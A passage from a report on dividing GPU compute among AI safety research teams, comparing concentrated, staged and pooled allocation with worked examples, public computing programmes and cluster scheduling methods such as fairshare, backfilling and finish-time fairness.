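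Barak and colleagues found that this guarantee disappears if each job has an additional cost that the manager incurs before learning the job's size. For an organisation that already owns its chips, that cost might be the weeks researchers spend preparing an experiment. A fixed order can then perform arbitrarily badly, especially when jobs are worth little more than they cost. Letting the manager stop early helps but doesn't solve the problem.

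A slightly more flexible rule does restore the guarantee. The manager fixes the order in advance, sets a budget threshold for each job, and skips any job whose threshold is higher than the remaining budget. In the example, the order could be B, C, D, E, with C running only if at least 50 units remain. An organisation could write down such a rule before the quarter begins, so that a team whose job is skipped already knows why.

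### Supercomputers that turn small projects away

Governments already use a version of concentrated allocation for their largest computers. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) gives researchers time on supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. For 2027, it will allocate up to 60% of the available time on two of them, Aurora and Frontier.

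The programme measures time in node-hours, where a node is one of the thousands of computers that make up the machine. INCITE expects awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine, often 100 times as much as more widely available programmes offer, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. A project should normally use about 20% or more of at least one of the machine's main resources, such as its processors or memory. INCITE may reject a request for less than 20% of the average award as too small, but it makes exceptions, such as for computer science work that needs much of the machine for a short time.

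INCITE accepts both single enormous calculations and large sets of separate runs, such as the same simulation repeated under many conditions. Safety experiments that repeat a modest training run dozens of times have the same form as these sets.

INCITE discourages "umbrella proposals", in which several small projects without a clear connection apply together to meet the size requirement. Applicants also have to show that their software runs efficiently on the machine, and they can apply to the laboratories for small amounts of computing time to collect the evidence. Panels of outside scientists judge each proposal's merit and likely impact, while the computing centres assess whether the team is ready to use the machine.

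For 2026, INCITE (2025) received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours, an average of about a million each. It funded 75 projects in many fields and gave the other applicants nothing. One team received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to build AI models for drug research, and another received 470,000 on Frontier to study the gas between galaxies. An organisation that divides one million GPU-hours among five safety teams can spread its risk across far fewer projects.

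Smaller projects have other ways to get time on the same machines. A separate programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, receives 10% to 30% of the time, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). INCITE itself sets aside 10% of its time for researchers who earned their doctorates in the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project.

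INCITE is a useful model for running a concentrated allocation, but it doesn't show whether concentrating compute produces more knowledge. It is meant for projects that can't run anywhere else, so their results can't be fairly compared with what many smaller projects would have achieved.

### Protecting the teams that lose

The most serious objection to concentrated allocation is that the same teams could lose every time. If each team's new experiments have the same size and value every quarter, B and C will always get the compute and A, D and E will never run anything. Researchers on those three teams would have good reason to leave, and the organisation would lose whatever they might have discovered later.

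Rotation solves this with little loss. If B and C run in one quarter and A, D and E in the next, the two quarters produce 201 points. Funding B and C both times would produce 208, so giving every team a turn lowers the total by about 3%. If the teams don't have new experiments each quarter, the only drawback of rotation is delay, because B and C have nothing left to run in the second quarter.

INCITE limits its awards of computing time to between one and three years. INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* require teams with multiyear awards to submit a renewal proposal for each year after the first. When the award ends, the team has to compete again with a new proposal to get more time.

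A cap on each team's share, another possible way to protect the losers, can make some experiments impossible. With a cap of 50 units, A can never run. With a cap of 40, only D and E can run, producing 31 points and leaving 60 units unused. INCITE has a softer limit and requires an especially clear reason from anyone asking for more than 2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora. A safety organisation could also limit how many quarters in a row a team can win, which would spread compute without making any experiment too small to work.

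The organisation might instead keep a small reserve for teams that don't win a large block. If it reserves ten units and E uses them, the other 90 go to A and D. The total is then 97 points, 7 lower than without a reserve. A 20-unit reserve lowers the total much more. The best use of the remaining 80 units is B and D, worth 78 points, and E's experiment raises the total to only 85, although the other ten reserved units could still be used for pilots. The right size for a reserve therefore depends on which experiments fit in the rest of the budget.

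Concentration can also look reckless, since the organisation may spend half its compute on an experiment that fails. Suppose each experiment has a 30% chance of producing nothing, independently of the others, and that the value estimates already allow for this. Funding B and C leaves a 9% chance that the quarter produces nothing. Funding A, D and E lowers that to about 3%, and a cautious manager might give up 7 points of estimated value for the reduction. An equal split is riskier than either option, with a 30% chance of producing nothing, because only E would have enough compute to run.

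The value estimates are uncertain too, and small errors can change which set looks best. If A's experiment is really worth 74 points instead of 66, the manager should have chosen A, D and E, worth 105 points, over B and C, worth 104. That mistake would lose only one point. Larger errors would lose more, and people may not be able to judge research well enough to avoid them. But the manager doesn't need accurate values to improve on an equal split. On the original estimates, either set produces at least 97 points, compared with 7 from equal shares, so most of the gain comes from giving the chosen experiments enough compute to work.

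## The case for funding in stages

A manager who funds B and C at full size spends the whole quarter's compute based on two estimates. With staged funding, the manager first tests those estimates with pilots. Researchers may learn little about safety from a pilot, but it gives the manager a chance to stop before the full-size experiment. Economists call the value of that chance "option value."

### Pilots in the five-team example

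Suppose the experiments planned by A, B and C each depend on an idea that has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound experiment is worth twice its listed value and an unsound one is worth nothing, so each experiment's average value stays the same. D and E carry no such risk. Without pilots, the manager would still choose B and C, which would yield 104 points on average.

A pilot uses 5 units of compute, and we assume for now that it always shows correctly whether the idea is sound. Running pilots for all three teams leaves 85 units. The eight possible combinations of results are equally likely.

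| A | B | C | Best use of 85 units | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Sound | A and E | 139 |
| Sound | Sound | Unsound | A and E | 139 |
| Sound | Unsound | Sound | A and E | 139 |
| Sound | Unsound | Unsound | A and E | 139 |
| Unsound | Sound | Sound | B and D | 132 |
| Unsound | Sound | Unsound | B and D | 132 |
| Unsound | Unsound | Sound | C and D | 124 |
| Unsound | Unsound | Unsound | D and E | 31 |

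The average is 121.9 points, about 18 more than without pilots, even though the manager no longer has enough compute to run two of the three large experiments. Without pilots, there is a one-in-four chance that B and C are both unsound and the organisation gets nothing for its 100 units.

If the pilots reveal nothing, the manager has 85 units left and only the original estimates to go on. The best choice is then B and D, worth 78 points. Suppose all three pilots are informative with probability q and otherwise all useless, and the manager can tell which. Staging beats 104 points when

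$$121.9\,q+78\,(1-q)>104,\qquad\text{that is, } q>0.59$$

If useless pilots pass or fail at random and the manager can't tell them from informative ones, q has to be above about 0.63.

Piloting only A and B works better than piloting all three projects. It leaves 90 units, which is enough to run A and D together, while a pilot of C would use 5 of those units and leave too few for both. If A is sound, the manager runs A and D for 156 points. If A is unsound and B is sound, the manager runs B, D and E for 139. If both are unsound, the manager runs D, E and an untested C, for an average of 81. This plan averages 133 points with informative pilots and 90 with useless ones, so it beats 104 whenever q is above 0.33.

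A sound idea can also fail its pilot, especially when the run is too small to show the effect. If the manager drops A or B whenever its pilot fails, the two-pilot plan still beats 104 as long as fewer than about 62% of sound ideas fail their pilots. The case for staging therefore depends on how well small safety experiments predict large ones, but the pilots don't have to be very accurate.

### Which idea to test first

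In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order for testing several ideas when the searcher will use only one. He described each idea as a closed box holding an unknown prize. The searcher pays a fee to open a box, then either stops with the best prize found so far or opens another.

The solution gives each box a reservation price, z. If c is the cost of opening the box and v is its unknown prize, z solves

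$$c=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-z,\,0)\big]$$

A box's reservation price is z if a searcher who already holds a prize worth z would gain nothing on average by opening it, because the expected improvement equals the fee. The best plan is to open the box with the highest reservation price first, and to stop once the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so the searcher doesn't have to compare every possible sequence.

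In Weitzman's example, a research department is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and would save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The omega process costs 20 and would save 240 with a probability of 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside how long the work takes, the reservation prices are

$$15=0.5\,(100-z_\alpha)\;\Rightarrow\; z_\alpha=70,\qquad 20=0.2\,(240-z_\omega)\;\Rightarrow\; z_\omega=140$$

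The department should develop omega first, although alpha alone is worth far more on average. It can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails. A safety organisation that will deploy only one of several safeguards has the same reason to test a long shot early, if success would make the other tests unnecessary.

In the full example, alpha takes one period to develop, omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The reservation prices are then much lower, at about 56 for alpha and 58 for omega. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, so omega's longer delay removes nearly all of its advantage.

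The rule also needs the strong assumptions that the prizes are independent and that the searcher opens one box at a time and keeps only one prize. Our five teams can run several experiments in the same quarter, so the manager can't rely on the rule to choose among them. Weitzman warned that the rule does not readily generalise, but he thought something like it should remain part of any good sequential plan.

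Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, study a searcher who may also take a box without opening it. This corresponds to funding an experiment without a pilot, as the two-pilot plan above does with C. When this is allowed, no simple ranking of the boxes gives the best plan.

### When to stop a project that has started

A manager can stop a project after a pilot, but a long project can have many such stopping points. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models a project that produces a benefit only if it is completed. At each step the manager pays for more work and learns more about the final benefit, and can stop at any time.

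Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ the benefit the manager now expects from it, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit. If the benefit follows a bell curve and σ shrinks in proportion to C, the manager should continue when

$$C\le \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y\mid Y\ge\mu\,],\qquad Y\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The right-hand side is the average of all values above μ on a bell curve centred on zero. For a project that needs another 50 points' worth of compute, the formula gives these cut-offs:

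| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 39 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 63 | About 0 |

If the manager could decide only once, the project would need an expected benefit of 50 in every row. Because the manager can stop later, a project with a low expected benefit but a wide range of possible outcomes can be worth funding for a few more steps.

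The case for funding in stages depends on information arriving steadily. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of wind-tunnel tests on small model aircraft, which remove much of the uncertainty for little of the cost. The manager can then set a low bar for expected benefit at first and raise it later. But if most of the uncertainty lasts until near the end, a large project needs an expected benefit close to its full cost before it begins. An experiment with a sharp threshold is an extreme case, since stopping it halfway gives the manager no new information. Staging helps with such an experiment only if the team can find a separate, small test that removes much of the uncertainty first.

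How long to keep testing an idea also depends on what other ideas are waiting to be tested. In *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-Rich Regime*, Schmit, Shah and Johari (2019) consider companies with plenty of ideas and too few users to test them on. In that setting, a classical test with high statistical power (one that rarely misses a real effect) can use samples very inefficiently, because each sample could have gone to an untried idea. A safety organisation with a long queue of proposals could apply the same reasoning to its pilots and drop weak ideas before the evidence against them is conclusive.

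### Successive halving and Hyperband

Machine-learning researchers already use software that allocates compute in stages when they search for good training settings, such as how quickly a model should learn. One common method is successive halving, which *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) traces to Karnin and colleagues in 2013 and Jamieson and Talwalkar in 2016. The program gives every candidate setting the same small amount of compute, ranks the results, discards the worse half and doubles the amount for each survivor. It repeats these steps until one candidate is left. *DEHB* (2021) explains that the method relies on approximations that take little compute, which in many problems are good enough to rule out poor candidates.

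With eight candidates and 96 units, there are three rounds of 32 units each:

| Round | Candidates | Units each | Total received by each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 28 |

If the minimum scale is 30 units, no experiment ever reaches it, and the organisation spends 96 units without a usable result. The same budget could have funded three experiments at full size. In general, with a budget of B units and n candidates, a finalist receives

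$$\frac{B\,(n-1)}{n\log_2 n}$$

Starting with four candidates would raise this to 36 units, so the manager should choose the number of candidates based on the minimum scale. Even 36 units is enough only if each round continues the previous run, because if every round starts from scratch, the largest single run has 24 units.

The early rankings may also be wrong. Given the spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured between identical training runs, a manager who compares two recipes on one run each would discard the better one about 30% of the time if the true difference were 3.2 points. More compute per candidate can fix this error, but some candidates, like the models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, show no improvement until late in training. Successive halving could discard such a model just before it improved.

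The method in *Hyperband* (2016) is a hedge against this problem. It runs successive halving several times, with a different number of candidates and a different first-round size each time. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a version in which no candidate can receive more than 81 units of compute and each round keeps the best third. Its five runs, known as brackets, start as follows:

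| Candidates at the start | Units each in the first round |
|---|---|
| 81 | 1 |
| 34 | 3 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 81 |

The brackets have roughly equal budgets. If early results are reliable, the first bracket finds a good candidate among many. If they are uninformative, the last bracket has still run all five of its candidates at full size. According to *DEHB*, Hyperband is therefore at most a constant factor slower than random search.

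That guarantee helps a small organisation less, because the constant reflects the compute needed to run all the brackets. Suppose the manager with 96 units splits them into just two brackets of 48. One can run a single 30-unit experiment at full size. The other can start four candidates and use successive halving, but its finalists would receive only 18 units each, too little to reach the minimum scale.

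A manager can still use the idea without implementing the algorithm. The two-pilot plan is a crude version of the idea, since it tests A and B but allows for funding C at full size without any early result.

### How public computing programmes stage access

Several governments offer researchers computing time in tiers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs ACCESS, which uses credits to allocate time on machines around the country. One credit covers about an hour on a single processor core, and a GPU-hour takes more credits, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) measure their AI tiers in GPU-hours. The tier sizes come from ACCESS's *Project Types*, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, *AI open access call* and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

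| Programme | Smaller tiers | Largest tier |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits | No fixed limit |
| UK AIRR | 10,000 GPU-hours, or 20,000 for small and medium-sized companies | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | More than 50,000 GPU-hours |

The UK's 10,000-hour tier equals one unit in the five-team example, or a fifth of a pilot, and the UK's largest awards equal 140 units.

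ACCESS releases up to half of a project's credits at the start in every tier except the largest. To get the rest, researchers submit a progress report of no more than three pages. A project that uses up its tier's credits can apply to the next tier, where its first instalment is half the new limit, less the credits it has already used. A team that has spent all 400,000 credits in the lowest tier would start the next with 350,000. Researchers who know they need more can apply to a higher tier straight away.

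The UK makes some researchers start with a small allocation of compute. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* requires new fellows to request the 10,000-hour tier before their fellowships begin, so they can do test runs and fix technical problems. Applicants to the largest tier had to show that they had used GPUs before and could not progress their research without more compute. That call closed in July 2026 and had up to 8 million GPU-hours available, enough for only five projects of the maximum size.

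The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has a Start-Up tier that gives researchers up to three months on one machine. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to run tests of several sizes and extrapolate to the full experiment before making a larger request. It lists failure to show readiness for the proposed scale as a common fault in applications.

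These programmes are good evidence that staged access is workable, but their small tiers mostly test whether a team is ready. A start-up project can show that the software runs and how many GPU-hours the full experiment will need. This would have helped the manager in the earlier example who didn't know whether B needed 50 units or 60. But it would not show whether B's idea is sound, and the gains in the example come from finding that out.

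ACCESS also has a rule that could leave a project with too little computing time to work, even after it passes review. When reviewers recommend much more time than the largest tier has available, a formula cuts every award, and cuts large awards more than small ones. The UK instead sorts proposals for its largest tier into three groups and awards time until the budget runs out, starting with the top group and using partial randomisation where necessary.

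### Delay

Staging takes time. A researcher who used NAIRR's Start-Up tier and then applied for a full project could need about seven months to begin the full project: two weeks for the first decision, three months for tests, up to three months for the second decision and three weeks to get onto the machine. EuroHPC takes up to four months to decide on regular projects and six on the largest ones, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. Safety research on a particular AI model may be of little use by then, because developers will have replaced the model.

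Most of this delay comes from panels that compare many outside applications, and an organisation with five teams doesn't need such panels. Public programmes can also handle small requests quickly. EuroHPC approves medium-sized AI projects within four working days and evaluates entry-level ones within two, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access AI Factories*.

The bigger risk for the five teams is that chips stand idle while the manager waits for results. The two-pilot plan largely avoids this, because D will run regardless of the pilots' results and can start on the first day. D and the two pilots need 40 units in total, which takes the whole cluster 36 days if the jobs can spread across all the free chips. If the manager decides by then, the remaining 54 days are just enough for A's 60 units. If the decision takes 45 days, E can use the extra nine days, but that leaves only 50 units,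 too few for A. The manager should therefore set a date for the decision as well as a budget for the pilots.

### Sunk costs

Staged funding only works if the manager is willing to stop a project partway through. People often find that hard once a project has used a lot of compute, and every stage gives a struggling team another chance to argue that the compute it has already used will be wasted unless it gets more.

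Under Roberts and Weitzman's rule, the manager ignores past spending and considers only the cost of finishing and the benefit that might follow. Suppose A has used 30 of its 60 units when disappointing results cut its expected value from 66 points to 40. The remaining 30 units could instead run D, which is worth 24 points. The manager should let A finish, even though 40 points would not have justified 60 units at the start. If A's expected value had fallen to 15, the manager should switch to D despite the 30 units already spent on A.

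The compute needed to finish a project shrinks as the project goes on. That can be a good reason to continue, but continuing for that reason can look the same as refusing to accept a loss. The manager can guard against confusing the two by writing down the lowest acceptable result before the run starts and asking someone outside the team to check it.

A manager who is unwilling to stop any project loses little more than the compute used by the pilots. In the example, a manager who ignored both pilot results and went ahead with A and D would still get 90 points on average, compared with 104 for one who skipped the pilots and funded B and C.

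### Pilots designed to pass

If a pilot's result determines whether a team gets 60 units, the team has an incentive to design a pilot that will succeed. It could choose an easy dataset, or run the pilot several times and report the best result.

Staging can still be the better plan when some unsound ideas pass their pilots. If all sound ideas pass and half of the unsound ones do too, the two-pilot plan averages 108 points, still above the alternative's 104. It falls behind only when about 60% of unsound ideas pass. The manager can keep that rate down by setting the measure and the pass mark in advance, or by having another team run the test.

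Even honest teams may stop proposing ideas that can't show anything at a small scale if they know that every large experiment has to pass a pilot. A better pass mark won't help, because teams never submit those ideas. The organisation would have to let some experiments go straight to full size, and choose them without any early results.

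## The case for a shared pool with scheduled turns

Equal shares, concentrated allocation and staged funding are all ways to choose which teams get compute in a given quarter. People who run shared computers usually keep the machine undivided and queue the jobs instead, so they only have to decide when each team gets its turn.

### Five experiments in two quarters

The simplest schedule for the five teams is a rotation in which B and C run in the first quarter and A, D and E run in the second, for a total of 201 points. This rotation also protects the teams that would lose out under a concentrated allocation. If each team instead had its own 20 units in each quarter and spread one experiment over both, only D and E could finish, for a total of 31 points.

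The organisation can still track how much compute each team has used. An equal share over two quarters is 40 units per team, so a team that uses more is borrowing from teams that use less.

| Team | First quarter | Second quarter | Balance after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lends 20 | Borrows 40 | Has borrowed 20 |
| B | Borrows 30 | Lends 20 | Has borrowed 10 |
| C | Borrows 30 | Lends 20 | Has borrowed 10 |
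| D | Lends 20 | Borrows 10 | Has lent 10 |
| E | Lends 20 | Lends 10 | Has lent 30 |

A, D and E have to trust that the second quarter's chips will be available, which has not always been true at AI companies. The loan only delays E's experiment, since it needs just 10 units.

Turns can be shorter than a quarter. If B and C each run on half the cluster, both finish on day 90. If B uses the whole cluster first and C follows, B finishes on day 45 and C still finishes on day 90. Running all five experiments this way, in the order B, C, A, D, E, cuts the value-weighted average wait for a result from 133 days to 108.

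Experiments can also run past the end of a quarter. A and B don't fit into one quarter together, but they can run one after the other and finish by day 99. All of this assumes that an experiment can use all 460 chips at once, which is easier for a set of repeated small runs than for a single training run.

### How a scheduler gives a large job its turn

Many clusters start with fixed quotas. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's main shared cluster, where a department cannot request more than its quota. Fixed quotas can leave one group's chips idle while another group waits. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a week of measurements from a university cluster whose 219 GPUs were split into 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. On average, the GPUs used 19.8% of their computing capacity, even though quota limits were keeping jobs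 in the queue.

Their remedy is to let teams borrow idle chips and to interrupt the borrower when the owner needs them back. In simulations using records of about 27,000 real jobs, utilisation averaged 71% and the average wait fell by 46%. But by default, a team can borrow at most twice its quota. With a quota of 92 chips, B could borrow 184, too few for an experiment that needs about 230.

A job that needs more compute than a team's borrowing limit allows never starts. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) studies Kueue, a widely used queueing system that lets teams borrow up to a limit. Users see only "Pending", whether their job will start in an hour or can't start at all. An organisation that wants teams to take turns therefore has to set the borrowing limit high enough for its largest experiment.

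The parts of a large training job exchange results after every step, so they all have to run at the same time. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *COMPASS-ABS*, explain that schedulers therefore give such a job all its chips or none, which engineers call **gang scheduling**. Without it, A could hold 240 chips and B 220, filling the cluster while neither experiment could start. Weng (2022) reports that 85% of job instances in a 2020 record of another Alibaba cluster were gang-scheduled.

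**Priority.** The scheduler also needs a rule for who goes next. Slurm, a common scheduler for research computers, adds up several scores, including how long a job has waited, how large it is, and how much its team has used recently. The last of these is the fairshare factor. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives it, in its simplest form, as

$$F=2^{-U/S}$$

S is the share of the machine promised to a team, and U is its share of recent use. A team that has used exactly its share scores 0.5, and one that has used nothing scores 1. Use counts for less as it ages, with a half-life that the operator chooses. With equal shares and a 90-day half-life, the five teams would score as follows.

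| Team | After B and C have run | After A, D and E have run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.79 |

After the first quarter, A, D and E move ahead of B and C, so the formula produces the rotation without a manager ordering it. Experiments that run for weeks need a half-life of months. Slurm's default is seven days, and with that setting B's score would be back up to 0.65 two weeks into the second quarter, as if B had received less than its share.

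According to SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, newer versions of Slurm rank teams by S divided by U, which would put these five in the same order. Under either method, a team that has used more than its share can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle, as SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* explains. The same guide suggests weights of 70% for fairshare and 15% each for size and waiting time. With those weights, a new job from B could not overtake one from A at the start of the second quarter, however long it had waited.

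**Backfilling** lets smaller jobs use free chips while a large job waits for enough of them. *Job Scheduling*, from NERSC (a US national computing centre), gives the example of a job that needs ten nodes when five are free and five more will be free in an hour. The scheduler can start a one-node job that lasts 15 minutes and a four-node job that lasts 59, because both will end before the ten-node job can start.

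Suppose C finishes ten days early, on day 80, and A is next in line. C's 230 chips are not enough for A, which has to wait until B finishes on day 90. D and E together need about 184 chips and would still leave enough for A on day 90, so the scheduler can start both immediately. The remaining 46 chips can run any job that ends within ten days.

Backfilling works only if the scheduler has a rough estimate of when jobs will end. Teams state a time limit for each job, and the scheduler may kill a job that exceeds it, so teams tend to request more time than they need. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations involved in British research computing, and they advise treating this padding as permanent. If a team requests 15 days for a pilot that needs nine, the scheduler won't fit it into the ten-day gap.

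**Reservations.** An operator can reserve chips for a job from a set date. Sigma2's *Scheduling* describes an automatic version in Norway, where a job gains one point for every minute it waits and receives a reservation at 20,000 points, after about two weeks. Other jobs can start before it only if they don't delay it. The chips have to be free when the reservation begins, so some may sit idle beforehand. If the running jobs end at an even rate over the preceding two days, and no available job is short enough to fill the gaps, clearing all 460 chips wastes about 11,000 GPU-hours, or roughly one unit.

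**Checkpoints and preemption.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run that can be used to resume it later. With checkpoints, a scheduler can preempt a job, or interrupt it to give its chips to a more urgent one. If B saves its work every hour, each interruption loses at most 230 of its 500,000 GPU-hours, plus the time it takes to restart.

Alibaba charges its departments more for guaranteed chips than for interruptible ones. Li and colleagues report that guaranteed jobs alone occupied 68% of the GPUs and interruptible jobs raised this to 93%. Only about 6% of training jobs were interruptible, compared with nearly 99% of offline inference, which includes running models through evaluations. A safety team that runs an existing model through thousands of test tasks can give up its chips more easily than one in the middle of training.

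An occupied chip may still be doing nothing. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) used data from the same cluster and found that 52.7% of job records never became ready to compute, even though the machines had enough GPUs. The gain in useful work is therefore smaller than the rise from 68% to 93%.

### Idle chips that a large job cannot use

A large job can be unable to start even when enough GPUs are free. GPUs usually come in nodes of eight, and those working on one part of a model need to be in the same node to exchange data quickly. Zhou and Wu give the example of three nodes with 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs. A job that needs two groups of four can't start, although ten GPUs are free, because only one node has room for a group.

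Quotas don't prevent this, because they set how many chips a team gets regardless of where the chips are. *HiveD* (Zhao, Han et al., 2020) showed that other teams' scattered jobs could block a team even when every team was within its quota. The blocked team could wait or accept scattered chips, which made a job in one example run five times slower. In a simulation based on two months of records from a cluster with 2,232 GPUs and 11 teams, sharing added more than 8,000 minutes, or over five days, to some waits. Two large teams with 37% of the total quota would have waited less on clusters of their own. When the researchers removed those teams and their chips, the other nine waited longer.

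HiveD gives each team a quota of blocks, such as one group of four GPUs and two full nodes. When a team asks for a block, the scheduler uses a free one of that size or splits one of the next larger size, and it rejoins the pieces when they become free. This keeps as many large blocks whole as possible. Zhao and colleagues proved that a team can always run on the shared cluster any job it could have run on a private cluster with the same quota. This helps a team whose job fits within its share, but not B, whose 230-chip job would not fit on a private cluster of 92 chips.

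Networks add another obstacle. In Alibaba's cluster of 155,410 GPUs, each lower-level switch connects 256 to 512 GPUs, and in one test, connections within a switch were 27% faster than connections between switches. Li and colleagues counted how many 256-GPU jobs could start with and without a rule that all of a job's GPUs had to be on one switch.

| GPU type | Jobs that could start on any switches | Jobs that could start on one switch |
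|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 3 | 0 |
| NVIDIA L20 | 5 | 0 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 15 | 4 |
| A chip from another vendor | 42 | 31 |
| Mixed types | 70 | 35 |

A safety team that can tolerate slower connections or less popular chips may start much sooner. It should first test how these affect its own job, because the effect depends on how much data the chips exchange.

Operators can also move running jobs closer together. Alibaba's software does this routinely, and in a replay of two months of records it reduced the number of partly filled nodes by 20.2%. It can't move 40% of tasks, because users have marked them as too important to touch. Zhou and Wu's scheduler also moves jobs, and they proved that, given a suitable mix of job sizes, it leaves at most two more partly filled nodes than the minimum possible. An organisation with 460 chips has about 58 nodes, so moving jobs this way would recover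 nearly all its scattered chips.

### What fairness rules guarantee

Researchers have proposed several rules for sharing a cluster fairly. Most guarantee that no team will be worse off than it would be with an equal share of its own, but that guarantee can be worthless to a team whose experiments need more than an equal share to run at all.

**Dominant resource fairness**, which Ghodsi and colleagues introduced in 2011, is for teams that need different mixes of resources. A team's dominant share is its largest share of any one resource, so a team that uses 10% of the GPUs and 30% of the ordinary processors has a dominant share of 30%. The rule makes these shares as equal as possible. If jobs are divisible, every team does at least as well as it would with an equal split of every resource. When only GPUs are scarce, the rule is the same as constrained equal awards. Every team then gets at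 least an equal share of the GPUs, or as many as it can use if that is fewer, but only E can run its experiment.

**Finish-time fairness** compares waiting times instead of amounts. The Themis scheduler, which Mahajan and colleagues presented in 2020, estimates for each job

$$\rho=\frac{\text{finish time on the shared cluster}}{\text{finish time on a private equal share}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the team gains from sharing. Themis regularly offers idle chips to the jobs with the highest ratios and tries to keep the largest ratio as low as possible.

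Suppose each of the five teams could keep 92 chips for as long as its experiment takes. Equal shares would then produce all five results, but team A's would take nine months. The table compares equal shares with the two-quarter plan and with running the experiments one at a time on the whole cluster, smallest first.

| Team | Days on its own 92 chips | Two-quarter plan: days | ρ | Smallest first: days | ρ |
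|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 272 | 180 | 0.66 | 180 | 0.66 |
| B | 226 | 90 | 0.40 | 81 | 0.36 |
| C | 226 | 90 | 0.40 | 126 | 0.56 |
| D | 136 | 180 | 1.32 | 36 | 0.26 |
| E | 45 | 180 | 3.97 | 9 | 0.20 |

The two-quarter plan is unfair to D and E by this measure, since both would finish sooner with chips of their own. If the smallest experiments run first, every team finishes earlier than it would with an equal share. E could finish in nine days without delaying the other teams much.

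Finish-time fairness is therefore still meaningful when an experiment needs a minimum number of total hours, but not when it needs more than 92 chips at once. A team that needs more than 92 chips would never finish on a private share, so its ratio is zero however long it waits, and the ratio provides no basis for prioritizing it.

Karma, which Vuppalapati and colleagues presented in 2023, keeps a ledger like the one above. Teams earn credits when others borrow their unused chips, and teams with more credits get priority when borrowing. The designers proved results about efficiency, fairness and honest reporting for teams whose needs change over time, but they assumed that each extra chip is useful until a team has all it asked for.

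If all five teams request their minimum in the first quarter, Karma gives the same result as dominant resource fairness. An organisation could keep Karma's credits but hand out whole experiments, starting with the team that has the highest balance. It would have to let balances fall below zero, because B needs 30 borrowed units before it has lent any. Karma's proofs would no longer apply, and E may have little use for a large balance if its experiments stay small. Teams could also bid for turns with credits, but they might not bid honestly.

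### Planning with a calendar or an integer program

Some computing centres set aside dates for their largest jobs. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility has a weekly "Big Run Day" on its Aurora supercomputer. Teams submit large jobs by Sunday evening, and operators raise the jobs' priority at the start of the week.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) holds Texascale Days, when researchers can use half or all of a machine. TACC's *Powering Discoveries* reports that more than two dozen projects ran on at least half of its Frontera supercomputer between autumn 2022 and spring 2023. *Texascale Days December 2025* (Brueschke, 2025) announced a week of such runs on another machine, each lasting two to four hours, for teams whose software had already worked on 64 nodes. Turns of a few hours are much easier to arrange than turns of 45 days, but the calendar works the same way. Every team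 knows its date in advance, and a team that isn't ready misses its turn.

A manager with more experiments and deadlines can turn the calendar into an integer program, a set of yes-or-no choices that a computer searches for the best combination. Let x be 1 if experiment i starts in week t and 0 if it doesn't. The experiment uses aᵢ chips for ℓᵢ weeks, and its value vᵢ(t) can depend on when it starts. The problem is then

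$$\text{maximise }\sum_i\sum_t v_i(t)\,x_{i,t}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t x_{i,t}\le 1,\qquad \sum_i a_i\!\!\sum_{\tau=t-\ell_i+1}^{t}\!\! x_{i,\tau}\le 460$$

The first condition is that each experiment starts at most once, and the second is that the experiments running in any week use at most 460 chips in total.

Suppose D's result is useful only if it arrives within 30 days, before a company releases a model. D needs 27 days on the whole cluster, so it has to go first. If the planned order was B, C, A, D, E, then B, C and A each finish 27 days later. Whether that delay is worth D's 24 points depends on how quickly the other results lose value, which the manager has to estimate and enter as vᵢ(t).

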